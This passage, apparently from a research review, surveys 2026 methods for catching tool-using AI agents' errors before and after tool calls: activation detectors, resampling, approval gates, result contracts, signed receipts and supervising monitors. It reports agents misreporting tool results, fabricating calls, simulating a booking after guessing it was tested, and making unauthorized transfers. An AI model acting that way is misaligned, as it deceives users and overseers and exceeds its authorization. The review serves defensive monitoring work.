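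A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, Yeats and colleagues' detectors also flagged about 34% of correct calls by the largest models and 50% to 60% of those by models with 8 billion parameters. The largest models got roughly one call in ten wrong, so the detectors would raise more than three false alarms for every wrong call they caught from those models.

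The detectors also do worse on data that differs from their training data. For wrong values, detectors trained and tested on Glaive had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.98. When Yeats and colleagues trained on Glaive and tested on the Berkeley tasks, or the reverse, the best results were around 0.70 to 0.75. Anyone using such a detector would probably need labelled calls from their own agent to train it.

The check would also need access to the model's activations, which are available for open models but generally not for commercial ones. Glaive's calculator-like requests are also an easy case because the numbers usually appear in the user's message, whereas the right refund amount comes from an earlier tool result. A reference call isn't always the only correct one, so some of the "hallucinations" in these tests may be calls that would have worked.

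### Resampling often repeats the mistake

Resampling needs no access to activations, so a company could use it with any model. But a larger test casts doubt on the near-perfect precision it had in Healy and colleagues' comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) drew ten samples per request from eight open models on the Berkeley tasks. It grouped calls that had the same tool and arguments, then calculated the semantic entropy, as in the checks on final answers. The average AUROC was 0.74. Healy and colleagues' resampling results for GPT-OSS would correspond to about 0.90, although the models and tasks differed.

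A score from a single pass did slightly better, at 0.78. It adds up how unsure the model was about each token in the call:

$$\text{uncertainty} = -\sum_{t} \ln p(y_t)$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $y_t$. The 0.78 version counts only tokens that affect the meaning, such as tool names and values. Counting every token gives 0.76.

Resampling does poorly because models write tool calls with much more confidence than prose. The average token probability was 0.97 for calls and 0.71 for answers to ordinary questions. Suppose the refund agent gives $94 a probability of 0.9 and $84 the remaining 0.1. There is about a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that all ten samples give $94, in which case resampling detects no disagreement. The single-pass score uses the 0.9 directly. Neither method helps if the model gives the wrong amount a probability close to 1.

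With more randomness or 30 samples per request, resampling rose to match the basic single-pass score on tasks that the tools could solve, but it took many times the computation.

Holding back uncertain calls prevents errors. On the simplest tasks, just under 92% of all calls were correct, and withholding the least certain 30% raised accuracy among the rest to 96%. Out of 100 calls, about three wrong ones would run instead of eight, but about 25 of the 30 withheld calls would have been fine. Delaying that many correct calls may be acceptable for large payments, but it would make routine lookups very slow.

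### Unsuitable tools and missing calls

A model can also be confident about a call to a tool that can't do the job. In an example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-4B had to find the area of a triangle but had only a body-mass-index calculator. It called the calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Its uncertainty was too low for the usual scores to stop the call.

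T-Lens looks in the activations for a sign that the available tools don't fit the request. It finds the relevant pattern by contrasting words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" with their opposites, so it needs no labelled mistakes. The final score is

$$s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e)$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty in the activations, $a$ measures how poorly the tools fit, and $e$ is the average uncertainty about each output token. The function $z$ puts all three on the same scale.

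Malagnino and colleagues tested this on 14 setups of open models. With the threshold set to block 5% of needed calls, T-Lens stopped 52% of unsuitable ones, compared with 35% for token uncertainty alone and 37% for asking the model whether its call was right. On a second benchmark, where the model had to choose among plugins, T-Lens stopped only 17%, while asking the model stopped 35%.

The threshold is the weaker part. When the researchers set it using requests written by experts and then applied it to requests from real users, T-Lens blocked 18.8% of needed calls instead of 5%. A company would have to set the threshold using its own traffic and reset it when that traffic changes.

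Checking tool calls before they run cannot catch a needed call that the model never makes. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls and left out some necessary ones. *ToolFailBench* (2026) describes two small models that made no valid calls on tasks that required them, and sometimes wrote answers as if a tool had supplied the values.

Ke and colleagues tried to predict such omissions from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 across six models. However, they ran each prompt eight times and kept only those on which the model left out the call every time or never, which removed the borderline prompts that live traffic will include.

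They also used their detectors to decide when to adjust the model's activations. Among prompts that required a tool, this raised the share with a correct call from 68.9% to 83.1%. It also cut the share of unnecessary calls on other prompts from 13.1% to 2.6%.

The refund agent's skipped eligibility check is simpler to handle. The harness can't detect the skipped step when it happens, but it can block the later refund call if the record contains no eligibility result for order 4417. This works with any model and needs no training, as long as the shop knows which steps must come first.

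### Holding irreversible actions

Ideally, an agent would stop before a payment or other irreversible action when something is wrong. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents do this. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence, means it should refuse or ask.

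The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it would only retrieve information. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after writing that the required verification tool was missing. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to have something outside the agent check tool calls before they run.

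An alternative is to ask a person to confirm each action, but people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a controlled test is more informative. In the test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

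An automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting this gate, and the testers had none of their own work at risk, so the gap may be smaller for people reviewing their own projects. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to a long series of small ones.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model checks tool calls before they run by reading them alongside the user's messages. It quickly judges each call that simpler rules haven't already allowed, then reasons more carefully about any it would block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true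 miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

This gate checks for unauthorized actions, which are only sometimes hallucinations. Anthropic removes tool results from the gate's input so that malicious text in them can't influence the decision. As a result, the gate can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. In the shop, it could stop a refund that nobody had asked for, but it couldn't detect that the lookup had returned $84, not $94. The shop would still need code that compares the two amounts.

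*POLAR* (2026) instead vetoes calls that the system has no acceptable way to undo. This improved the average score of four of the six airline agents tested. Someone has to describe each new set of tools to the gate first, including how to reverse their actions.

Sometimes the tool can prevent the mistake. Suppose two of the shop's customers have the same name and the agent is about to refund the wrong one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested a lookup that returns no customer until the user gives a detail, such as a street, that matches only one record. Agents completed almost as many tasks as when only one customer had that name, provided the user knew the street and answered truthfully. Without this lookup, the newest models checked for a second customer only when a tool's result indicated that there was one. A confirmation question helps only if the answer can distinguish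 the two records, so "Which street do you live on?" is more useful than "Shall I refund your kettle?"

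## Can a wrong tool result be caught before the agent uses it?

A tool can return a wrong result even when the agent calls it correctly. Before passing a result to the model, the harness can test whether it meets conditions that any correct result would meet. This catches errors that break a rule code can test, but it misses wrong values that fit all the rules. When a test fails, the harness must either warn the agent or withhold the result, and experiments from 2026 suggest that this choice matters as much as the test.

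### Conditions a correct result must meet

Software engineers call a set of such conditions a contract. A precondition must hold before a tool runs and a postcondition must hold afterward. An invariant is a condition that should always hold. For the shop's order lookup, the invariants might be:

- The order number in the result is the one the agent asked for.
- The item prices add up to the order total.
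- The delivery date is no earlier than the order date.
- If the result states a number of rows, it contains that many.

If a fault changed the total of order 4417 to $48 but left the kettle's price at $84, the second rule would catch the error. The last rule would catch the half-empty table in Kaynar and colleagues' revenue task if the tool stated how many rows the table should have.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition for its calls and a postcondition for its results. The harness discards any result that fails its postcondition, so the agent can't build on it. On MCP-Universe, a benchmark with real tools, postconditions rejected the results of 11.8% of tool calls. More than half of those results were empty, although an empty result is sometimes correct. GPT-5.2 averaged a 57.0% success rate with all the checks, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2%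 without postconditions, so checking results helped more than checking calls.

### Learning the rules from past results

Writing rules by hand takes a long time if an agent has hundreds of tools. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, use code to find the rules in results from runs without faults. The code records which fields normally appear and what type of data they hold. It also looks for these patterns, and keeps a rule only if it held in every example:

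- A field that repeats an input, such as an order number, matches that input (at least two examples).
- A number is always positive (three examples).
- A field such as order status takes one of a few known values (four examples, with at most eight different values).
- Two numbers follow a fixed linear formula (four examples).
- Two dates always come in the same order (two examples).

This takes less than two seconds for 400 normal runs and needs no language model. But a rule based on four examples may reflect a coincidence. If none of the shop's example orders had the status "returned", the first returned order would set off a false alarm.

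Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, estimate a learned rule's false-alarm rate as

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

where $n$ is the number of good results on which the rule held. Four examples give about 17%, and it takes 98 to get down to 1%. An exact check follows from what the request means, not from examples, so their system, SilentGuard, gives it a rate of zero.

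### Exact checks that query the tool again

Some wrong results have no internal inconsistency. Suppose an agent asks a database how many kettle orders customers returned, but misnames the "returned" filter, so the database ignores it. The database reports success and gives the number of all kettle orders, 400. The true answer is 30, but 400 is also a plausible count.

SilentGuard's harness sends two more queries and tests whether

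$$N(\text{kettle, returned}) + N(\text{kettle, not returned}) = N(\text{kettle})$$

where $N$ is the count the database gives. If the filter works, this is 30 + 370 = 400. If the database ignores the filter, it is 400 + 400 = 400, which is false. The harness repeats the test for every condition in the request, at a cost of two extra queries each.

When a tool returns a list, the harness checks that every record meets the filter, that none appears twice and that the length matches the stated total. It can also change a filter's value and check whether the count changes. If the service publishes its parameter names, the schema check described earlier rejects a misnamed filter before the request runs.

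### Silent faults in 15 real services

Dip and colleagues sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research services, such as databases of genes, proteins and scientific papers. Eleven of the services returned a wrong or incomplete result without reporting an error for at least one kind of flawed request.

Ten services ignored a plausible but incorrect filter name and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Three services ignored a valid filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. Six of the 14 services the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without a warning. Changing the filter's value exposed 26 of the 28 ignored filter names. These figures measure how services respond to such mistakes, not how often agents make them.

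The way a service publishes its rules affects whether a flawed request produces an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent flawed requests to services from 27 vendors. When the schema stated the limits on a parameter, all 111 flawed requests that the service couldn't interpret correctly produced an error. When only the written description stated the limits, 44 of 61 failed without an error. The requests went through Monid, a company the researchers are affiliated with, and its software raised 110 of the 111 errors. So the result mostly shows that software can enforce a rule only if it has the rule in a form it can read.

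Sometimes the fix is as simple as listing a tool's accepted values in its schema. One people-search tool accepted 18 department names, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. Twelve models chose an invalid name in all 88 attempts. After Li and colleagues added the accepted names to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed this way.

### What SilentGuard does with a failed result

If a result passes every check, the harness gives it to the agent unchanged. If the result fails, the harness repeats the call once and uses the new result if that passes. After a second failure, the action depends on the check:

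- Exact check: the harness removes the value and tells the agent that it couldn't verify it.
- Learned check: the agent gets the value with a warning.

The harness withholds a value when it fails a check with an estimated false-alarm rate of 1% or less, but no learned rule in the experiments had enough examples to qualify. For counts, the harness also controls the final answer. It rejects an unverified count twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

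In the main test, agents had to count how many records in an invented catalog met two or three conditions. Six types of fault made the catalog return wrong counts or mishandle filters, even when the agent repeated a query. Across seven open models, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7%. On questions without faults, accuracy was 84.9% with or without it.

SilentGuard achieved this almost entirely by not answering. Under faults, 95.8% of runs gave no count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one fault that broke only queries containing "not". The agent's original count was usually right, but the check's own queries failed.

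Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $\lambda$, withholding is better when

$$\lambda > \frac{16.4 - 2.4}{74.0 - 1.7} \approx 0.19$$

So under these faults, withholding is worthwhile even if a wrong count does only a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. In a harder test, agents had to list the matching records, and the researchers had written the faults after finalizing the method. SilentGuard cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%, so withholding was worthwhile only if a wrong list did at least about 1.9 times as much harm as a right one did good.

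The harness can instead repair the count by calculating it another way. This method recovered 57.3% of the correct counts on the original faults, with only 3.0% wrong. On six new types of fault, tested without a model, this method gave 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard gave 53 wrong counts, all caused by faults its check couldn't detect.

For nine of the real services, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one incorrect filter name. SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Rejecting unknown parameter names did just as well without the other checks. The error message listed the valid names, so the agent could often correct its request. Checking only whether a filter had any effect produced slightly fewer wrong answers (17.8%) but far fewer correct ones (25.7%). An early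 error that explains the mistake is therefore better than withholding a result later, but it only works when the parameter's name is wrong.

### Do agents act on a warning?

Dip and colleagues also tested whether the harness needs to withhold the value. They had an LLM judge assess each count with or without the results of the extra queries. With those results, the judge flagged 82.4% of runs with a fault and 13.9% of clean runs. That false-alarm rate would be a much bigger problem if faults were rare.

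When the judge only advised the agent, 71.2% of answers under faults were still wrong, and the agent reported the count anyway in 77.4% of the flagged runs. When the harness blocked the flagged counts, 6.1% of answers were wrong. Blocking barely helped when the judge lacked the query results. In that case 70.8% of answers were wrong, because the judge could not reliably tell which counts to block.

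The same pattern appeared when the harness used the count check directly, without a judge. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers under faults:

| Response to a failed check | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| Warn the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
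| Accept only checked counts, but leave the failed one visible | 8.8 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 36.1 |
| Withhold the failed count (SilentGuard) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Telling agents that they could decline to answer helped a lot, but not consistently. Among the open models, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%. When agents had the same permission but no check, 73.3% of answers were wrong. Leaving the failed count visible was also risky, because agents on the open models often kept changing the query until a different count passed the check. The GPT-5.6 results are harder to interpret because company policy prevents the researchers from releasing the logs.

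Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, also found that warnings had little effect. They inserted wrong answers into web search results and labelled the results' reliability "Low" or "High". Six models used the wrong answer in 70.3% of cases when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". The small effect isn't surprising, because a label like this gives the agent much less information than a failed check does.

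Better detection alone is not always enough, because agents can notice a problem and still pass on the wrong value. When two Qwen reasoning models used wrong arithmetic from a code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of final answers that used a wrong value warned the user.

### Warnings that offer another tool

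When a result breaks a learned rule, Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor always leaves the result in place and only adds a warning, which includes the broken rule and a list of tools that could do the same job. In one case, a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of a number. The warning described this error and listed the original tool and another weather service. The agent could use either tool or ignore the warning.

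They tested the monitor on tau-bench's retail tasks, on AppWorld and on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with substitute tools.

| Test | Completed without notes | Completed with notes |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, two DeepSeek and two Qwen models | 35 of 320 | 90 of 320 |
| ToolMaze, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| tau-bench, invalid order status, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
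| tau-bench, payment doesn't match items, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, new tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |

The gains were largest where the fault usually stopped the agent from finishing. An invalid order status probably leaves the agent unable to tell whether it may cancel or return an order. A mismatched payment matters less, since the agent can often process a return without that figure. When most runs already succeed, there are few failures for a note to prevent, and it may distract the agent in the other runs. On the payment fault, nine runs succeeded only with the notes and nine only without them.

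The choice of score also matters because a task can count as completed despite a wrong value, as in Kraishan's comparison of end states. In another test without notes, Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the false value in 122 runs. It reached a later tool call or the final answer in at least 27 of them, and 17 of those still counted as successful. A warning that prevented the error in those 17 runs wouldn't improve the completion rate.

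Most of the benefit seems to come from the list of substitute tools. In one ToolMaze experiment, the harness attached a warning to every result, good or bad. Agents completed 29 of 114 tasks without warnings, 30 with warnings alone and 43 with warnings that included the list. Dip and colleagues similarly found that adding recovery tools to their warning reduced wrong counts from 70.1% to 37.2%, although most agents then said they couldn't determine the count.

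The list came from ToolMaze's own descriptions of which tools can replace each other. A shop with only one order database has no second lookup to list, so the same kind of note would probably help less there.

### When to warn and when to withhold

The two papers seem to disagree about warnings because they measure different things. Panthi and Abdelfattah show that a warning can help an agent finish a task when there is another way to do it, while Dip and colleagues show that a warning doesn't reliably stop an agent from reporting a number it should reject. Even with the notes, agents failed 230 of the 320 ToolMaze runs in the main test.

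The harness should withhold a value that fails an exact check and, where possible, tell the agent which other tool to try. For example, if the item prices for order 4417 don't add up to the total, the harness should withhold the total rather than leave the agent to decide whether to refund that amount.

The case for warning the agent instead of withholding the result is weaker when the check is learned. On 80 ToolMaze tasks, agents succeeded 33.5% of the time with warnings and 32.1% when the harness withheld the results, a difference too small to show which works better. Warning is still the more sensible default, because a learned rule may be wrong and withholding good data can stop a task that would have succeeded.

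Warning the agent or blocking the result doesn't help if the check misses the fault. In Dip and colleagues' counting test, Panthi and Abdelfattah's learned rules flagged only 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of clean ones. Wrong answers stayed above 70% with either response.

A retry can still fix a temporary fault, as it did in Tao and Yin's tests. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, sending every call twice had a 60.4% success rate, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard, which repeats a call only after a failed check. But sending every call twice also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a safer method, in which the harness checks the current state before retrying. The shop's harness would look for an existing refund on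 order 4417 before sending another.

### Faults that pass every check

An exact check isn't available for every tool. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations in the documentation of 13 public services. All 43 searches and lists allowed an exact check, but only five of the 16 lookups by identifier did. The shop's order lookup is a lookup by identifier. If the database wrongly gives $48 as both the kettle's price and the order total, the sums agree and repeating the lookup returns the same answer. To catch the error, the harness would need an independent record, such as the payment company's record of what the customer paid.

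The count check has a similar limit. When Dip and colleagues built a service whose false counts were consistent with each other, the check caught at most 2.8% of them. The check also can't detect when the agent left a condition out of its request. In a list, a record that shouldn't be there is easier to find than a missing one, unless the service states the correct total. An exact check can also raise a false alarm if some records have missing values or the data changes between queries.

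Learned rules are weakest when the error is in ordinary text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system that stored an error page as if it were content. The model then wrote a false report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Panthi and Abdelfattah based eight types of fault on Wu's incidents, and their monitor flagged about 46% of the resulting faults. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but six of 27 inside plausible text. It caught three of ten error pages and none of the eight truncated results.

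A tool can also return a correct result for a request that doesn't match what the user asked for. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, users asked for certified pre-owned cars, but the tool's description mentioned only "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the model requested used cars and got a plausible list. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. No rule about the result could have detected it, because the list was correct for the request the tool received. Detecting it requires comparing the tool call with the user's request.

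## Can an agent's claims be checked against the record of its tool calls?

An agent can misreport a tool's result even when the tool works correctly, or describe a call it never made. The harness runs every call, so it can check the agent's claims against its own record. This works well for specific claims such as a price or a count, but it can't show whether the tool was right. When the answer is a large table, it is usually safer not to have the model copy the data.

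### How agents misreport their tools

In one of the airline runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy. The agent looked up the booking, which showed an original payment of $161, but it told him the payment was $131 and the upgrade would cost $69. He agreed, and the agent changed the booking, which took $209 from his gift card. The run still got full marks. Cao and colleagues say that the agent understated the original price to make the upgrade look cheaper. But a lower original price would make the price difference larger, so a mistake seems at least as likely. Either way, comparing the message with the lookup would have shown that the $131 figure was wrong before the agent charged him.

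An agent can also misreport a tool's result while giving the right answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the tests behind the model's release, describes a math problem whose answer was 491. A faulty tool returned 492, but the model said the tool had returned 491. A detector that checked only whether the answer was true would pass this message, while one that compared it with the record of tool calls would flag it. The message should be flagged because the user otherwise wouldn't learn that the tool was broken.

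Anthropic traced the error through the model's internal activity. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that figure overrode the tool's. Anthropic therefore doesn't think the model intended to deceive. After the model wrote 491, however, activity associated with deception appeared, which suggests that the model then detected the mismatch, though it didn't correct the report.

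Sometimes there is no call to misreport. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks* had an agent book travel on a website that wouldn't open. 

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that guessed it was in a test environment and decided to "simulate the booking process". The guess was correct, but a real customer would need a real ticket. The record of a simulated booking contains no booking call.

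Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. It also reports that the model more often follows instructions to state falsehoods it considers fairly harmless. Companies still have reason to check what their agents report.

### What a signed receipt contains

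Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the harness writes a receipt for every tool call. The receipt contains:

- an ID and the tool's name
- a hash of the inputs and a hash of the output (a hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data changes the code)
- the number of results
- key facts from the output, such as names, dates and prices
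- the time of the call and how long it took
- a signature.

The harness calculates the signature as

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{ID} \,\|\, \text{tool} \,\|\, h_{\text{in}} \,\|\, h_{\text{out}} \,\|\, t)$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the two hashes, $t$ is the time, and $\|$ means joining the items together. HMAC is a standard method for combining data with a secret key $K$. The harness can repeat the calculation later to confirm that the signed data hasn't changed. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID, but never the key. It can write down an ID it has made up, but it can't produce a valid receipt to go with it.

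The formula leaves out the number of results and the key facts, although Basu says the signature covers the count. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change a count from 2 to 3, and the signature would still be valid. Adding the missing fields to the formula would fix this.

The gap matters little for ordinary hallucinations, because the model can't edit the stored receipts. If one company runs both the harness and the check, a plain log that the model can't write to would probably work almost as well as signed receipts. Signatures are more useful when the receipts pass through systems the company doesn't control.

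### Checking a message claim by claim

NabaOS asks the model to label each claim in its answer with the kind of evidence behind it and the ID of the relevant receipt. Basu takes the categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy concerned with how people come to know things. For the refund agent, they would work like this:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the harness checks |
|---|---|---|
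| Direct tool output | "The kettle cost $84" | The receipt has the same value |
| Inference | "The kettle seems to be faulty" | The facts behind it are in a receipt |
| Comparison | "It cost more than your toaster" | The comparison is valid |
| Outside source | "The maker's website lists a recall" | The agent opened that website |
| Absence | "You have no other orders" | The search returned nothing |
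| No evidence | "You'll get a voucher" | Nothing, so it flags the claim |

Suppose the agent searches for a customer's orders and the tool returns two, a kettle for $84 and a toaster for $30. The harness stores receipt R1 with a count of 2 and both prices. The agent then writes, "You have three recent orders. The kettle cost $84, and I have refunded it." It cites R1 for the number of orders and the price, and R2 for the refund.

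1. The harness finds R1 and confirms its signature.
2. It compares "three" with the count of 2 and flags the claim.
3. It compares $84 with the kettle's price in R1, and the claim passes.
4. It looks for R2 and finds no such receipt, because the agent never called the refund tool. It flags the refund as a fabricated call.

Ordinary code can make all of these comparisons, and it is faster and more predictable than a groundedness check. But the code relies on the model's labels to determine which values to compare. According to Basu, Claude models supplied the labels in about 92% of responses, GPT-4 in 88% and open models in 85%. NabaOS treats an unlabelled response as having no evidence, so it would flag many sound answers from a model that often omits the labels. Basu says the code can catch invented receipt IDs, wrong counts and false claims of absence without labels.

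The check on inferences is weak because NabaOS doesn't test the agent's reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that the customer was too late to return the kettle, the claim would pass as long as the delivery date and the return window were in the record. NabaOS still shows the user that the claim is the agent's own conclusion.

### How well receipts worked in a test

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Each had a request, simulated tool outputs and an agent's response. In 1,200 of them, Basu had inserted an error into a correct response, and the other 600 were clean. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds per response.

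The alternatives did worse. A small classifier that used features of the response found 68% of the errors with 10% false alarms. Comparing each claim with the tool output by similarity of meaning found 52% with 18% false alarms, and asking the model twice found 45% with 12% false alarms.

| Inserted error | Share NabaOS detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
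| Wrong value | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Each type had 200 cases, so the overall rate should be the plain average of these figures, 87%. The results by language do average 91%. Basu doesn't explain the difference, and the lower figure is safer to use.

The artificial errors are a bigger limitation. To create a fabricated call, Basu inserted an ID that didn't exist. A system that looks up IDs should find this kind of error the easiest to catch, so it is odd that it missed 5.8% of them. A real agent may just write "that's all sorted for you", which contains no ID, count or price to compare with the record. Basu acknowledges that real hallucinations may be subtler than the inserted ones.

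NabaOS also gives each response a trust level. Claims at the highest level, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 23.4% for "Unreliable". Claims with no tool evidence were correct 71.2% of the time. Missing evidence is therefore a reason to check a claim, but deleting every such claim would remove mostly true ones.

### A valid receipt for a wrong result

A receipt can't show that the tool's output was correct. If the faulty database returns $48 for the kettle, the harness signs a receipt for $48, and the agent's report of $48 passes. Basu says the system doesn't protect against this. A receipt also can't show that the agent made the right call, so a mistaken $94 refund still has a valid receipt. So does a refund that the tool reported as successful but never paid. Catching these errors requires checking the call, the tool's output or the final state.

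Some companies also hand tasks to an outside agent whose tool calls they can't record. Basu suggests checking such an agent indirectly, such as by opening every web page it cites, repeating its calculations and comparing important figures with a second source. These checks take 200 to 500 milliseconds and can fail even when the agent did nothing wrong, for example if a website has changed or blocks the request.

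### A monitor that asks for a second answer

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor uses the same kind of record, but without signatures or labels. Once a tool error appears in a run, a supervising model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents) reads the record after every step. It can intervene up to five times per run, for example by instructing the agent to stop repeating a call that won't succeed or to try another source.

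The other part checks the final answer in four stages. Suppose a shop manager asks how much a customer has spent this year, and the tool returns orders of $84, $30 and $45, which add up to $159.

1. Value check: code picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. It objects if none of them is there.
2. Restatement: if the answer contains no value to check, such as "I have worked out the total", the monitor asks the agent to state its result and checks the next reply.
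3. Recalculation: if the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code works it out again from the rows the agent retrieved. An answer of $195 would fail. This stage runs before the value check can reject anything, because the correct $159 doesn't appear in any tool output either.
4. Drift check: a language model decides whether the agent answered a different question, for example by giving the average order instead of the total. Its instructions tell it not to judge the facts or the arithmetic, and never to reject an honest report that the data was unavailable.

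The value check is quite lenient because it only tests whether a value appears somewhere. An agent could give the toaster's $30 as the price of the kettle and pass. An answer with one real value and one invented value would also pass.

The monitor still helped considerably on the runs with injected tool faults:

| Outcome | No monitor | Monitor without drift check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
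| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The weakest agents improved the most. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek-V4. For Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrication fell by 6.9 points, which is a good tradeoff only if a wrong answer does at least roughly as much harm as a right answer does good.

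It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from checking answers. The supervising model also gives advice during the run, and advice from a stronger model could by itself help a weak agent find another way to get the data. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test the supervisor alone. The supervisor also makes most of the monitor's model calls, averaging 6.4 per run, while the final check needs at most one.

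The monitor helped much less on truncated data, for the reasons given earlier, and fabrication there fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

### Why ask for a revision instead of blocking?

An early version of the monitor had a language model decide whether the final answer was fabricated. The model rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were right. It had no way to verify most answers and was mainly guessing from how they looked, so Kaynar and colleagues used code for most of the decision instead.

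They also changed what happens when the monitor rejects an answer. Blocking those 39 correct answers would have kept them from users, so the monitor now describes the apparent error and lets the agent revise and resubmit once. An agent with a correct answer can submit it again, so a false alarm may add only one extra turn. The recalculation stage did reject correct answers because it misread some tasks, such as those asking for a total in another currency.

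Asking the agent to revise also has drawbacks. An agent may abandon a correct answer when challenged, which may partly explain why Haiku's share of correct answers fell. It may also repeat a wrong one. Dip and colleagues found that agents often reported a count after being warned that it had failed a check, so they recommend withholding the value. Whether to block the message or ask for a revision depends on the check. When the agent claims a refund and the record contains no refund call, the harness can safely block the message. When a value is merely missing from the tool outputs, there may be a good explanation, so asking the agent makes more sense.

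### Errors from copying tables

An agent often has to present a table that a tool returned, such as a list of flights. Usually the harness puts the table into the model's prompt and the model writes it out again, so it can get any cell wrong. In the 2026 workshop paper *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang measured these errors in a company's travel agent. The test used 50 queries in four formats, with saved results from real flight-search services. The model received the list of flights and instructions for presenting it, so it didn't have to search for or choose anything.

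By Hoang's measure, the model corrupted 11% to 13% of cells in the three formats where it rewrote the data. The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows. Requiring the output to follow a schema didn't improve the average, but it helped the model get through the largest tables.

Hoang's scoring gives a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, so one missing flight makes every cell in the table count as corrupted. If 6 of the 50 tables had lost a row and the rest were perfect, the corruption rate would be 12%. This strictness is defensible, since a traveler can't book a flight that the table leaves out. But these percentages may reflect a few truncated tables more than scattered wrong values, so they don't mean that one cell in eight contained a false value.

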